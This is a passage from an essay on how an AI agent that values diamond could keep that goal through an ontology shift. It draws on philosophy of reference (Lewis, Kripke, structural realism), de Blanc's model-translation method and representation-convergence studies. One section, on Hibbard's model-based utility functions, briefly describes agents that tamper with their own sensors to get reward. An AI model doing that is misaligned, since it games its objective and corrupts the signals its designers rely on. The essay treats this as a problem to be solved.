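where Δ*x* and Δ*p* are the spreads in position and momentum and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Suppose a cloud chamber locates an electron to within a tenth of a millimetre. The smallest possible spread in its velocity is then about half a metre per second, while the fast electrons that leave such tracks travel at over a hundred million metres per second. No one looking at the track could notice the difference. "Electrons have a definite position and momentum" is false without qualification, but Hao argues that it is true of electrons as they appear in a cloud chamber.

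The description must keep the attributed properties, because a record of procedures alone would not exclude phlogiston. Phlogiston chemists also had repeatable experiments. According to Hao, their term fails because nothing leaves a burning body in the way they described, however carefully one specifies the conditions.

It's less clear that an agent could always draw this line itself. It must decide that an electron in a cloud chamber comes close enough to having a position, and that nothing in a burning candle comes close enough to being phlogiston. Physicists can calculate how small the error is for the electron. For phlogiston, the agent would have to consider rival interpretations such as Hasok Chang's, in which the word could have come to mean chemical potential energy. Hao's proposal makes it much easier to write an accurate D, but the agent still needs a standard for how closely a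 candidate must match it.

Hao also disagrees with Rivat about what terms refer to outside the tested range. Rivat advises us to assume that a term does not refer in unexplored domains until there is evidence that it does. Hao worries that "electron" would then name one thing at low energies and perhaps another at high energies. She argues that the description helps a speaker single out the referent but does not become part of the term's meaning, just as seeing a cat helps someone name it without becoming part of the name's meaning. On her view, once physicists had singled out electrons, their word covered electrons everywhere.

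This affects whether the diamond agent should value diamond that forms deep inside another planet, at pressures its designers never tested. Hao's view supports counting it if the new model shows it is the same kind of lattice. Rivat's caution is still useful as advice about evidence. The agent should not assume the lattice is the same just because its old theory predicted it.

### The rule for the diamond agent

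Combining Psillos's formula with the restrictions from Rivat and Hao gives the agent this rule:

1. Before the shift, record the phenomena Φ, the procedures that produce them and the conditions under which they occur.
2. Write D as an account of how diamond causes Φ, and leave out any claim that nobody has tested under those conditions.
3. After the shift, find the causes of Φ in the new model and describe them at the scale of the original tests.
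4. Reject every cause that does not behave as D requires under the recorded conditions.
5. If one kind remains, value it wherever it occurs. If several remain, report them all. If none remains after a thorough search, report that diamond has no successor.

When the agent discovers nuclei, it finds that its designers had tested carbon by scratching, heating and burning the stones. These tests involve a few electronvolts per atom, while breaking up a carbon nucleus takes millions. "Carbon atoms have no parts" therefore never entered D. A carbon nucleus with its electrons behaves as the old theory said a carbon atom behaves, so the agent goes on valuing diamond. It does not start valuing protons separately, because they lie below the scale of the tests.

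The designers can complete the first two steps before the new theory arrives, using Hao's instructions for writing down experiments and the part of Rivat's method that relies on ranges already tested. They can estimate how far the old theory will remain accurate in untested conditions only if the theory has a suitable mathematical form and there are data. Putnam's corrections are available early only if the designers have answered the right questions. Iikawa and Sasaki's core description has to wait for the new theory, as does any check that the new theory explains the old observations. The third and fourth steps also have to wait, but by then D is fixed, so the agent cannot adjust it to favour a convenient candidate.

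One objection is that the requirement to cause Φ does not help determine the reference. Serebrinsky and Borge (2021), in *Términos teóricos y teorías híbridas de la referencia*, argue that if D is detailed enough to identify the referent, D alone determines the reference. If D is incomplete or may be false, causal contact determines it instead. They conclude that Psillos has not combined the two theories in either case. They also object that he uses the wrong causal relation, since the causal theory of reference concerns how a thing causes people to use a word, whereas his formula concerns how it causes a phenomenon.

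Causal descriptivism may not be a distinct theory of reference, but its two requirements can still give an agent different answers. Suppose the stones in the drawer turn out to be glass with a hard coating that contains no carbon. The coating causes the scratches but doesn't fit D, while diamond in a distant mine fits D but didn't cause those scratches. The formula requires both, so it gives "diamond" no referent. An agent that followed it strictly would ignore the mine, even though its designers' utility function, which counted carbon bonds, would have given the stones there full value. The agent should therefore report which requirement each candidate failed, so that the designers can tell it to go to the mine.

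## Matching the relations between things

The rules so far have the agent look for whatever lies behind its samples. The agent can instead compare its two world models as wholes. Under the structural criterion, a valued object survives as whatever takes its place in the relations that the new model preserves. For example, if carbon atoms in the old model form four bonds and build hard crystals, and some cluster of particles in the new model does the same, that cluster is a carbon atom.

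The criterion comes from structural realism, which John Worrall introduced in 1989 as the view that successive theories can describe the world as having the same structure but different contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), his main example was the change from Fresnel's elastic ether to Maxwell's electromagnetic field, in which he found that form carried over but content did not.

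### Translating in both directions

De Blanc turned the idea into a procedure for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model enters a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. A model with *n* states consists of two kinds of table:

- a *transition matrix* Tˣ for each action *x*, with *n* rows and *n* columns, in which column *j* gives the probability of each next state if the agent does *x* in state *j*;
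- an *output matrix* A, with one row for each possible sensor reading, in which column *j* gives the probability of each reading in state *j*.

The agent keeps the same body when it changes its mind about physics, so both models have the same actions and readings.

The agent needs a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. A new state may correspond to several old ones, so φ gives each new state *s* a probability φ(*r*, *s*) of being old state *r*. The agent can then value *s* at the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

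U₁(*s*) = Σ U(*r*) · φ(*r*, *s*), summed over the old states *r*.

A good map should depend on how the two models work, not on how their states are labelled. If the models differ only in their labels, the map should pair each state with its exact counterpart, and if they differ slightly, it should come close to doing so. To achieve this, de Blanc adds a second map, from the old model to the new one. He calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.

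Each model should then be able to simulate the other. To predict what action *x* does in the new model, the agent can translate its current state into the old model, apply the old transition matrix T₀ˣ, and translate the result back. The combined matrix, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to the new transition matrix T₁ˣ. The agent should also be able to predict its sensor readings through either map.

De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a distribution *p* with an approximation *q*:

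D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

It is zero when the two are equal and grows as *q* gives less probability to outcomes that *p* makes likely. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

An implementation needs this version because the formula printed in de Blanc's paper contains an error. Its sensor terms have φ⁻¹A₀φ where they should have A₀φ, and φA₁φ⁻¹ where they should have A₁φ⁻¹. In his example, φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀φ has three rows, so their product is undefined. His prose correctly compares A₁ with the old output matrix applied after the map.

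### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tries the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and moving into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

He searched for the best maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the fit. This can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. The table gives the map he found and the resulting utilities, first for his agent's goal and then for an agent that assigned 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four old cells.

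| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if only the right end counted | Utility if the old cells had 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc allows that, "stretching plausibility a bit", one might instead have sent it to the cell before the end, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

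The second set of utilities is harder to assess. Every step to the right was worth 1 in the old corridor, but in the new one the first and last steps are worth 1 and the two in the middle about half as much. If the agent had valued its distance along the corridor, we would expect equal steps, with utilities of either 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25, 3 or 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The map cannot produce either set, because it depends only on how the corridor works and not on why the agent liked being on the right.

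De Blanc also checks how much information survives translation into the new model and back. An old cell returns to itself at least 85 per cent of the time. He makes a second slip here, printing the probability that the third old cell comes back as the first as 0.137, when his own matrices give 0.001. The column with the wrong entry adds up to 1.136 instead of 1. The error does not affect the utilities.

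In the other direction, the middle cell of the new corridor returns to itself only 28 per cent of the time, so his description of the round trip as nearly perfect is too generous. The maps also predict poorly from that cell. Moving right from it takes the agent to cell 4, but the translated old model gives that outcome a probability of about 36 per cent and the right end about 50 per cent. These errors don't matter to an agent that values only the end of the corridor, but they would concern one that valued the middle cell.

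The method does not scale to diamonds in this form. φ needs a column for every state of the new model, and a patch of space with 100 sites, each with or without a carbon atom, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. In practice, the agent would probably get its map from the science that caused the shift. For example, a physicist who discovers the nucleus also learns that atoms contain nuclei, which is much of the translation between the old model and the new one.

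### Two rooms that look alike

Even with unlimited computing power, the method can fail to determine the goal. Suppose a model has two rooms that look the same to the agent's sensors, and the agent's only action is to move from one to the other. The agent assigns utility 1 to the first room and 0 to the second. It then adopts a new model that also has two rooms and works exactly the same way.

One map matches first with first and second with second. Another map, S, swaps them. Here S is also the transition matrix T, since the action swaps the rooms too. Swapping twice changes nothing, so

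S T S = T and A S = A.

Both maps therefore have a divergence of exactly zero. The first keeps the utilities at 1 and 0, but the second swaps them, so the agent now wants to be in the other room.

De Blanc's criterion rejects a map that sends each room to both old rooms with equal probability. Such a map would make the agent indifferent, but its translated predictions are 50/50 where the model's own are certain, which adds four bits of divergence. The random starting point of the search then determines which of the two extremes is chosen.

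The choice of map is harmless if the agent also uses that map to translate its beliefs about where it is, because the errors cancel. It does harm when the new model includes information that wasn't translated from the old one. For example, if a new instrument shows that the agent is in the first room, the agent must know which old room that corresponds to.

The corridor avoids this problem because its ends are distinguishable. A mirror-image map would predict that moving right leads to the left end, which would not match the agent's sensor readings. So the method relies on the agent's actions and sensors, which connect both models to the same world, as well as on the relations among hidden states. Where those connections do not distinguish two objects, the structure may not either. A single labelled sample, such as a scratch on the wall of one room, would then be enough to tell them apart.

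### Relations that fit anything

Without such connections, structure would hardly constrain the agent. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, made this objection to Bertrand Russell, who held that we know only the structure of the external world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can have any structure, because we can always define relations that give it that structure.

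For example, a million grains of sand can be paired with the million carbon atoms in a speck of diamond, one grain to each atom. If two grains count as "linked" when their atoms are bonded, the links have exactly the same pattern as the bonds, so the heap of sand has the structure of diamond. An agent that valued anything with that structure could accept sand instead of looking for carbon.

Philosophers often discuss the objection in terms of a theory's Ramsey sentence, which states only that some things are related as the theory describes. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) warns against concluding that such a sentence states only how many things exist, because the sentence also requires the theory to be right about what people observe. The agent's sensor readings provide a similar constraint in de Blanc's formula.

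In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis replies that the charge of triviality does not show that claims about structure are uninformative, and suggests that such claims may be the most we can hope for. This reply may help someone who wants to know how much we can learn about the world, but not an agent that has to choose between a heap of sand and a diamond.

A better reply for the agent is to count only *natural* relations, those that figure in causes and laws. Pulling on a carbon atom moves the four atoms bonded to it, but pulling on a grain of sand does nothing to the four grains linked to it, because that link exists only in our pairing. This restriction excludes the sand, but it is not itself a fact about structure. The agent has to get its list of natural relations elsewhere, presumably from the laws of its new model, and then depends on those laws being right.

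An objection similar to Newman's has recently appeared in research on neural networks. Researchers who want to know how a network solves a task often look for a *causal abstraction*. They propose an algorithm and search for a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, such that changing a state affects the output as changing the matching variable would. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

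They also demonstrated the problem in practice. One task was to work out which of the people named in a sentence receives something. Even for language models with random internal settings, which had learned nothing, the researchers found maps under which the models matched an algorithm for the task 100 per cent of the time. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, that without constraints on translation every neural network implements every algorithm.

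The usual constraint is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the space of internal states but not bend it. This blocks the trivial results, though some networks seem to store information in ways a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, but they did find that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. So an agent has some reason to trust a candidate for diamond that a simple map finds, but very little if the map has to be elaborate. The agent should also fix the permitted complexity before it searches.

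### Whether silicon takes diamond's place

Restricting the agent to natural relations does not rule out real duplicates. The bonds in a silicon crystal are as natural as those in a diamond, and they form the same lattice. If the agent recorded only that each atom bonds to four others of its kind, silicon fits that description as well as diamond does, and the agent will value the silicon in a computer chip as if it were diamond.

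The agent should exclude silicon, and the structural criterion can exclude it if the record is detailed enough. Diamond also has relations to things outside the lattice. It scratches silicon, burns to carbon dioxide and, unlike silicon, lets visible light through. Its bonds are about a third shorter than silicon's. The old model also contained silicon, with its own number and behaviour, so a map of the whole model has to include both substances. A map that swapped them would make false predictions about almost every experiment.

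The same reasoning applies to carbon-13. The old model had no neutrons and made the same predictions for every carbon atom, so a map that follows those predictions sends carbon-12 and carbon-13 to the same old state. Carbon-13 diamond therefore gets the full value of diamond, which matches the default from the designers' utility function.

De Blanc's formula selects the map with the lowest divergence, however high that is, so it gives each new state some counterpart in the old model even when the new model contains no diamond. If silicon is the closest thing to diamond, the agent may value silicon, which would be false persistence. To conclude that diamond has no successor, the agent needs a limit on the divergence it will accept.

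Such a limit may not be enough, because structure sometimes survives when the object does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's oxygen theory both treated combustion, respiration and the calcination of metals as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse. A structural map could therefore match "gives off phlogiston" with "takes in oxygen". An agent that valued phlogiston would then value whatever is ready to combine with oxygen, such as charcoal and unrusted metal. The relations are real, but most philosophers would say that phlogiston never existed.

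Worrall would probably not count this against structural realism. He thought that attempts to find a referent for abandoned terms such as "ether" missed the point, because what survives is the structure. That can satisfy a scientist, but an agent that values an object also needs a reason to think that the surviving structure belongs to that object.

### Concepts that survive translation

De Blanc's method begins once the agent has both models. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask how an agent could choose concepts that are sure to have a translation in a model it has not yet seen.

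They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the predictions with *latent* variables, which the agent infers and does not observe. Alice's latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
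- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from either part alone, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are zero or very small, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer in any region gives the temperature of the whole gas. Once we know that temperature, we can learn almost nothing about how molecules move in one region from how they move in a distant one.

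If Alice's latent variable is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then anyone who knows Bob's can work out Alice's. This is because everything the two parts share must pass through Bob's variable, and Alice's variable is something they share. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latent variables come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, so Alice's must be recoverable from X₁ alone, and the same goes for X₂.

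The result tolerates small errors. Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the recorded one. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can predict the recorded answer with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

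Something similar plausibly holds for the diamond agent's stones. Any chip of a diamond is enough to identify the kind of crystal it came from, and once the kind is known, the vibrations of atoms in distant chips are nearly independent. If so, a later theory that makes the same predictions about the chips and fully explains what they have in common must contain the information that they are diamond, even if it has no word for diamond. This comes closer than de Blanc's method to a test that designers could run before the next theory arrives.

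However, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell say the agents still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents. Many pairs of observables also have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two observables become independent once we know some quantity that each determines.

A natural latent may also contain more than the designers wanted. It includes everything that can be learned from each part on its own. Two chips of the same stone, for example, share their isotope mix and colour as well as their lattice. The agent can be sure that all of this information will survive translation and still not know which part of it to value. The designers may also value something that is not a natural latent of anything, such as the beauty of a particular necklace.

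### Structure shared by trained networks

Whether learned models share enough structure to translate between them is partly an empirical question. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that neural networks converge on a shared way of representing the world as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of translation. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models give the same text entirely different lists. The researchers trained a system called vec2vec to translate between two models without using any text embedded by both. Like de Blanc, they learned maps in both directions. They trained the maps to produce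 lists that looked like the other model's, preserve the relations between pairs of texts, and return each list nearly unchanged after a round trip.

They trained each translator on a million text passages from each side and tested it on new ones. For each translated embedding, they checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the right text. Across twenty combinations of models, it was right 82 to 100 per cent of the time. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91 per cent to zero when they removed the round-trip requirement, and did the same when they instead removed the requirement on pairs of texts.

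The translators also worked on tweets, which are far more colloquial than the training text. Accuracy was above 90 per cent for 17 of the 20 combinations, although each tweet was matched against only 800 candidates. Accuracy was much lower on medical records, at 1 to 60 per cent for translation between models built on different base networks. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, succeeded between 0 and 72 per cent of the time. Training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts, as de Blanc did with his corridor.

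Other studies measure how much structure models share without translating between them. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the apparent convergence was an artefact, because larger models and comparisons across many layers produce higher scores by chance. They shuffled the data to estimate these chance scores and corrected for them. Larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours, but several measures of overall similarity largely stopped rising with model size.

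You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that this comparison mixed up two differences. The neighbour measures capture *which* items are related, while the overall measures also depend on *how far apart* they are. To separate the two, they compared 12 language models with 17 vision models (204 pairs) on 1,024 images with matching texts. Their local measure counted how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. Their global measure joined all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, then counted the links that both networks contained.

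All 204 pairs shared more structure than chance would explain on both measures, and larger models generally shared more. The researchers then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. At a moderately strict setting, only 5.8 per cent of the local agreement and 5.5 per cent of the global agreement remained. Some of this drop is automatic, because at that setting a 1 per cent difference in length removes almost two-thirds of the weight. The advantage of larger models also faded as the comparison became stricter, which is more informative than the drop itself.

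Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend in overall similarity when researchers apply it to the best score over many layers. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

These results suggest that a model that learned its own ontology will probably group things much as other models do, which is encouraging for designers who need to find "diamond" in it. But similar groupings do not fix the boundary of a valued concept. In models trained on descriptions of jewellery, moissanite is likely to be one of diamond's nearest neighbours, yet two such models could classify different stones as diamonds. High average accuracy can also hide errors about the valued concept. A translator that is right about 99 per cent of 8,192 texts is wrong about some 80 of them, and those could include every text about diamond.

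The networks in these experiments also learned from human photographs and writing, so they may agree because their data was similar. None of them had gone through an ontology shift, such as replacing atoms with quantum fields. The poor results on medical records are a better guide to what such a shift might do than the results on tweets, because the medical records were much less like the training text.

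*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic concern that similarity between two models may be a spurious correlation unless something determines what a representation is about. An agent can guard against this by using the structural map only to propose a candidate for diamond, then showing the new model the stones in the drawer. If the candidate does not respond to the diamonds, or responds just as strongly to the foils, the match is wrong.

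## Finding what still fits the old description

An agent may have no samples of what it values and no working copy of its old model, only a list of what it used to believe. The descriptive criterion needs nothing else, and it comes in three strengths:

- **Exact fit:** the object persists if exactly one candidate satisfies every claim on the list.
- **Best fit above a threshold:** the object persists as the candidate that satisfies the most claims, provided that it satisfies enough of them.
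- **Weighted cluster:** some claims count for more than others, and any candidate qualifies if the claims it satisfies add up to a set total.

The idea of a cluster comes from John Searle and Peter Strawson, who proposed in the late 1950s that a name refers to whatever satisfies enough of the descriptions a speaker associates with it. Raatikainen's *Theories of Reference* describes this as the standard view until Kripke and Keith Donnellan attacked it.

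### Defining a term by its theory

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, David Lewis (1972) explains how a list of claims can define a word. He imagines a detective who tells a group of guests that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and describes what each of them did. The guests have never heard these names before. But if they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum. The detective could have explained the murder just as well without using the names, by saying that three people did these things.

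Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gives the general method. He calls the new words of a theory its T-terms and all the words people already understood its O-terms. (The "O" doesn't stand for "observational".) For diamond, the method has four steps:

1. Join the claims into one sentence, T[diamond]: "Diamond is clear, scratches glass, sparkles when cut and is made of carbon."
2. Replace the T-term with a variable, which gives T[*x*].
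3. State that something satisfies the result: ∃*x* T[*x*]. This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, named after Frank Ramsey. It has exactly the same consequences as the original sentence among statements that don't use the word "diamond".
4. Define diamond as the one thing that satisfies it: diamond = the *x* such that T[*x*].

If nothing satisfies T[*x*], the word names nothing, like "the moon of Venus". Lewis thinks the same is true if several things satisfy it, because "the moon of Mars" doesn't pick out either of that planet's two moons.

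This requires exact fit, which Lewis knew was too strict. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the story is true of nobody, but the guests can still work out who Y is. Lewis therefore lets a term name whatever comes *nearest* to fitting the description, as long as it is near enough and nothing else is equally near. He remarks that nearness is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand", though an agent needs the analysis.

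Lewis argues that scientists deduce identifications such as that of light with electromagnetic radiation, whereas the usual view at the time was that they chose them to make their theories simpler. By definition, diamond is whatever satisfies T[*x*]. According to the new physics, a certain lattice of nuclei and electrons is the only thing that satisfies T[*x*], so diamond is that lattice. Deduction is attractive in an agent because it leaves no room to favour a convenient candidate after the shift. The only discretion is in writing the description and deciding what counts as near enough.

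### A specification that has to find its match

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposed something similar for artificial agents. Hibbard wanted to stop agents from tampering with their own sensors, which an agent rewarded for webcam images has reason to do. His agent first learns a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the model's contents. Because the designers can't know beforehand what variables the model will have, they provide a specification, perhaps a text, a photograph or a table of numbers, and the agent looks for the part of its model that matches. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this matching exist and doesn't describe them.

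In his first example, the environment has three true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The new *s* is true if exactly one of *r* and *v* was true, but one time in a hundred it takes the opposite value. The agent can see *s* and *v* but not *r*, and it can overwrite its own readings. It gets a utility of 1 whenever a particular one of its actions matches the variable it does not observe.

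The readings usually repeat in a cycle of seven. Two true-or-false variables have only four joint states, too few to track such a cycle, so the agent infers a third variable, and the specification matches it. The agent then has no reason to overwrite its readings. As long as it observes *s*, it knows the next value of *r* and can earn 1 on every step. If it overwrote its readings, its guesses would eventually be no better than a coin toss, and its average would fall to 0.5.

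Hibbard acknowledges that the learned model might contain no unobserved variable, or more than one, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding a match. He also allows the match to change as the agent revises its model, and this is where an ontology shift could do damage. The description "the variable I can't see" fits *r* only because of the sensors the agent has. If the agent acquires a sensor that shows *r*, no variable is unobserved any more, so the goal no longer refers to anything, even though the agent can now observe *r* directly. If a better model contains a second hidden variable, the specification matches two things, although *r* itself hasn't changed.

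Hibbard expects designers who know the physical world to write specifications flexible enough to find the objects they describe. This seems reasonable for his example of a person named John Smith, because the designers can describe him in many independent ways. It is less reassuring for objects that the designers know only through a theory.

### Scoring the stones

Suppose the designers of the diamond agent give the four claims weights that add up to 1: clear 0.2, scratches glass 0.3, sparkles when cut 0.3, and made of carbon 0.2. A candidate's score is the total weight of the claims it satisfies,

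S(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ · *f*ᵢ(*x*),

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of claim *i*, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is 1 if *x* satisfies the claim and 0 if it doesn't. "Made of carbon" here means carbon alone, so moissanite, which is half silicon, fails that claim. The last column of the table uses different weights: clear 0.1, scratches glass 0.3, sparkles 0.1 and carbon 0.5.

| Object | Claims it satisfies | Score, first weights | Score, second weights |
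|---|---|---|---|
| Clear diamond, of any isotopes | All four | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Moissanite | Clear, scratches glass, sparkles | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Carbonado | Scratches glass, carbon | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Silicon crystal | Scratches glass | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Graphite | Carbon | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With the first weights, moissanite, an imitation, outranks carbonado, a real diamond, so any weighted-cluster threshold low enough to admit carbonado also admits moissanite. Exact fit excludes moissanite but also excludes carbonado, which is a false loss. Best fit selects clear diamond when there is some, but would select moissanite in a world that contained only the other four.

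Lewis's version of the cluster has the same problem. To allow for a few mistakes, he defines a term by a long "or" statement that lists every way *most* of the claims could be true. With four claims, "most" means at least three, so moissanite, which satisfies three, meets the definition, and carbonado, which satisfies two, does not.

The second weights reverse the order. Both stones scratch glass, so that claim makes no difference between them, and carbonado ranks higher whenever

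*w*(carbon) > *w*(clear) + *w*(sparkles).

But a large weight on carbon also raises the score of graphite, which now ties with moissanite. A threshold of 0.6 would still separate the diamonds from everything else in the table, but anyone can find such weights after deciding which stones should pass.

### What could justify the weights

One possible reason to give some features more weight than others is that they are better evidence of diamond. A jeweller might count how often diamonds sparkle and how often other stones do, and give the most weight to the features that best distinguish diamonds from other stones. These weights would help the jeweller recognise diamonds, but they can't define diamond, because the jeweller already had to know which stones were diamonds to do the counting.

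The designers could instead work out the weights from their own choices. If they would rather have a black stone made of carbon than a clear one made of something else, the inequality above must hold. Each choice constrains the weights further, and the designers can make them before the shift, when they don't yet know which candidates will turn up. Their choices will depend on why they want diamond. A jeweller who prefers moissanite to carbonado isn't making a mistake, and the first set of weights may describe her goal quite well.

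A sum of weights is also the wrong form for some goals. If no amount of sparkle can make up for a lack of carbon, the designers should make carbon a requirement. Lewis draws this distinction when he discusses whether people can be wrong about being in pain. A claim can be one member of a cluster in a theory, or a condition so important that nothing violating it is even a near miss. For diamond, the agent could require carbon and a total of at least 0.3 from the other three claims, using the first weights. Clear diamond and carbonado pass. Moissanite and silicon fail the carbon requirement, and graphite fails because it satisfies none of the other claims.

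This is much better than adjusting the weights until carbonado scores highest, but it makes the result depend heavily on one claim, and "made of indivisible atoms" would have been the wrong one to choose. The designers also can't expect to learn from the old theory which claims are essential. *Naming the Colours* (Lewis 2010), which applies Lewis's method to colour words, concedes that everyday theories have no sharp line between non-negotiable and provisional claims, and denies that there is a hidden fact about where the line lies. Lewis is fairly relaxed about this, and writes in his summary of the essay that things that fill a role imperfectly are "imperfect deservers of the name" but may deserve it quite well. A speaker can tolerate that much indecision, but an agent about to convert a planet into something needs a definite answer.

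### When the description fits somebody else

Kripke's main objection to descriptive theories comes from speakers who know very little about the person they name, like the man who knew only that Feynman was a famous physicist. Other speakers have a description that fits the wrong person. Raatikainen mentions one whose only belief about Columbus is that he was the first European in America, which is true of some unknown Viking. Using a cluster of descriptions doesn't help when the speaker has only one.

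In Kripke's best-known imagined case, a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and was credited with the proof. Many people know Gödel only as the man who proved this. By the descriptive criterion, they are referring to Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thinks they obviously are not. Researchers have since tested that judgement in surveys.

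An agent could easily make this mistake. Suppose its designers want it to preserve Gödel's letters, but describe Gödel to it only as "the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete". If it learns about Schmidt, it will start preserving Schmidt's letters instead. Similarly, an agent that knows diamond only as "the hardest mineral" will abandon diamond as soon as it finds a harder one. Superlative descriptions are especially risky because something else can come to fit them without any change in the diamond.

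A descriptivist can reply that the speaker also has a description such as "the man my teachers called Gödel", which brings the chain of communication into the description. But this reply only works if the causal theory has identified the right chain. For an agent, a simpler reply is that its designers can know more than the speakers in these examples. They can give it dozens of claims from different sources, so that one false claim has little effect.

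Some words work as descriptions, and defenders of the causal theory have always accepted this. Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, cites Kripke's example of "Jack the Ripper", which refers to whoever committed most of a certain series of murders. If each victim had a different killer, there was no Jack the Ripper. Raatikainen suggests that "phlogiston" is similar. The descriptive criterion therefore works for a kind of case that the causal criterion handles poorly, and an agent told to catch the Ripper should use the descriptive one.

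### Candidates that fit equally well

Under Lewis's rule for ties, a term names nothing if two candidates fit equally well. This would be harsh for an agent, which would have to give up its goal because more than one thing fit the description. Rudolf Carnap's earlier treatment allowed the term to name one of the candidates, but gave no reason to choose either. Lewis thought his stricter rule was acceptable in science because theorists can reasonably hope that only one set of things will make a good theory true.

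John Winnie had offered a proof that this hope is never fulfilled. Lewis answers that Winnie found his extra satisfiers by reinterpreting old words, such as "is bigger than", as applied to unobservable things. If the old words keep their meanings, most of those satisfiers disappear. The same answer applies to the heap of sand in Newman's objection, because the grains aren't *bonded* in the word's existing sense.

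Sometimes two candidates will still fit the old description equally well. An agent should then report the tie and protect both candidates in the meantime, since its designers would rarely want it to value neither.

### When the description's own words disappear

Lewis's answer to Winnie assumes that the old words are still there, but an ontology shift can remove "carbon" and "glass" along with "diamond".

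The agent can treat "carbon" as another T-term and look for carbon and diamond together, as the detective's audience looked for X, Y and Z, so that each helps to identify the other. But terms defined together can also all fail to refer together. Lewis accepts this for words such as "pain" and "belief", which would all name nothing if everyday psychology turned out to be badly wrong.

If the agent does this for every word in the description, no fixed meanings are left to exclude the unwanted satisfiers. Lewis discusses this situation in *Putnam's Paradox*. He uses the name *global descriptivism* for the view that all terms get their referents at once, from an assignment that makes the total theory true. Putnam had argued that in a world with enough things in it, some assignment of referents always makes a consistent theory true. A consistent total theory could then never be false. Adding more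 claims doesn't help, because their words can get new referents too.

The agent could describe diamond in terms of sensor readings, which are part of both models. But a display of diamond pictures could satisfy that description.

Gradual change is another danger. Lewis considered two ways to define a term after scientists revise its theory. They can use the latest version of the theory, so that the term's meaning shifts slightly with every correction, or keep the original version and let the term name whatever comes closest to satisfying it. He found both defensible and didn't choose between them. For an agent, keeping the original version is much safer. Suppose each of three shifts preserves 80 per cent of the current description, and the agent rewrites the description each time to fit what it has found. Every shift meets a threshold of 0.8, but only about half of the original description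 may survive (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

### Natural kinds as better referents

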